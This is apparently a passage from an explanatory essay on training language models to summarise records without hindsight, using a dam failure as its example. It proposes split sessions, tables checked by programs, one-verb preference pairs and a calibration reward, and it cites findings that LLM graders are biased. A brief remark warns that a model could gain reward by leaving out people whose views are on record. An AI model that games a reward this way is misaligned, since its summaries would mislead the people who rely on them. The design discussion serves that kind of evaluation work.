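Each person has a separate row, so the table can record disagreements. It also lets a developer withhold the outcome from the model while it judges what people believed. One session could fill in the table from documents dated before the flood, and a second could write the summary from the table and the news of the failure. The first session might still use what the model learned about a real disaster in training, and the second could still change "1 in 10" to "knew", but an editor would see at once which session had made the mistake.

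A program can check parts of such a table without judging the prose. Kwon's program rejects a note if the original statement was hedged but the "CERTAINTY" field marks it as a plain assertion, or if the original named a speaker but the "SOURCE" field is empty. A similar program could flag any summary that uses "knew" where the table gives a probability below 1. A person or a model would need to review the flagged summaries, since some, such as "the engineer knew that there was a 1 in 10 chance", are correct.

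### Pairs and rewards

Developers could also train the model to choose better verbs without a table. These methods are proposals too.

In preference training, a model sees two answers to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely. For this purpose the two answers would differ in a single verb:

- The engineer knew that the slab was cracked.
- The engineer feared that the slab was cracked.

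The first is better, because the inspection found the cracks. If the record contained only a rumour of cracks, the second would be better. The training set needs roughly equal numbers of each kind of pair, or the model will learn to prefer one verb. Each pair should also appear with both outcomes and the same preferred answer, so that the model doesn't learn to use the outcome to choose.

Short pairs avoid a known weakness of model graders. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 biases, including one related to answer length, and found that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were susceptible to several of them. A grader that favors long answers might prefer a description of the evidence to a plain "knew" just because it is longer. But a model can't learn to replace "the company" with "the manager" or "would" with "could" from pairs that differ in one verb,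 so the set should include pairs for those choices as well.

A reward can cover a whole summary. If *c* is the confidence in the record and *r* is the confidence that readers infer, a simple reward is

reward = 1 − |*r* − *c*|.

A summary that makes an estimate of 0.10 look like 0.60 gets a reward of 0.50, as does one that makes an estimate of 0.90 look like 0.40. The reward doesn't depend on the outcome. A reward for agreeing with known facts, by contrast, could encourage hindsight, because "knew the spillway would fail" would pass the check only if the spillway failed. A summary that leaves out a person whose views are on record should get no reward, so that the model doesn't benefit from the omission.

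Training on dams may not improve summaries of wars or trials. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports a related experiment that trained models to describe more accurately what had influenced their answers. On a reworded test, training raised the scores of one small model, Qwen3-8B, by 0.21 and 0.15 on two kinds of influence that it had trained on, but by only 0.04 and 0.08 on two that it hadn't. Part of the difference arose because the model already did better on the unfamiliar kinds before training. A developer should keep some types of event out of the training set and use human readers to measure the outcome shift and both kinds of error on those.
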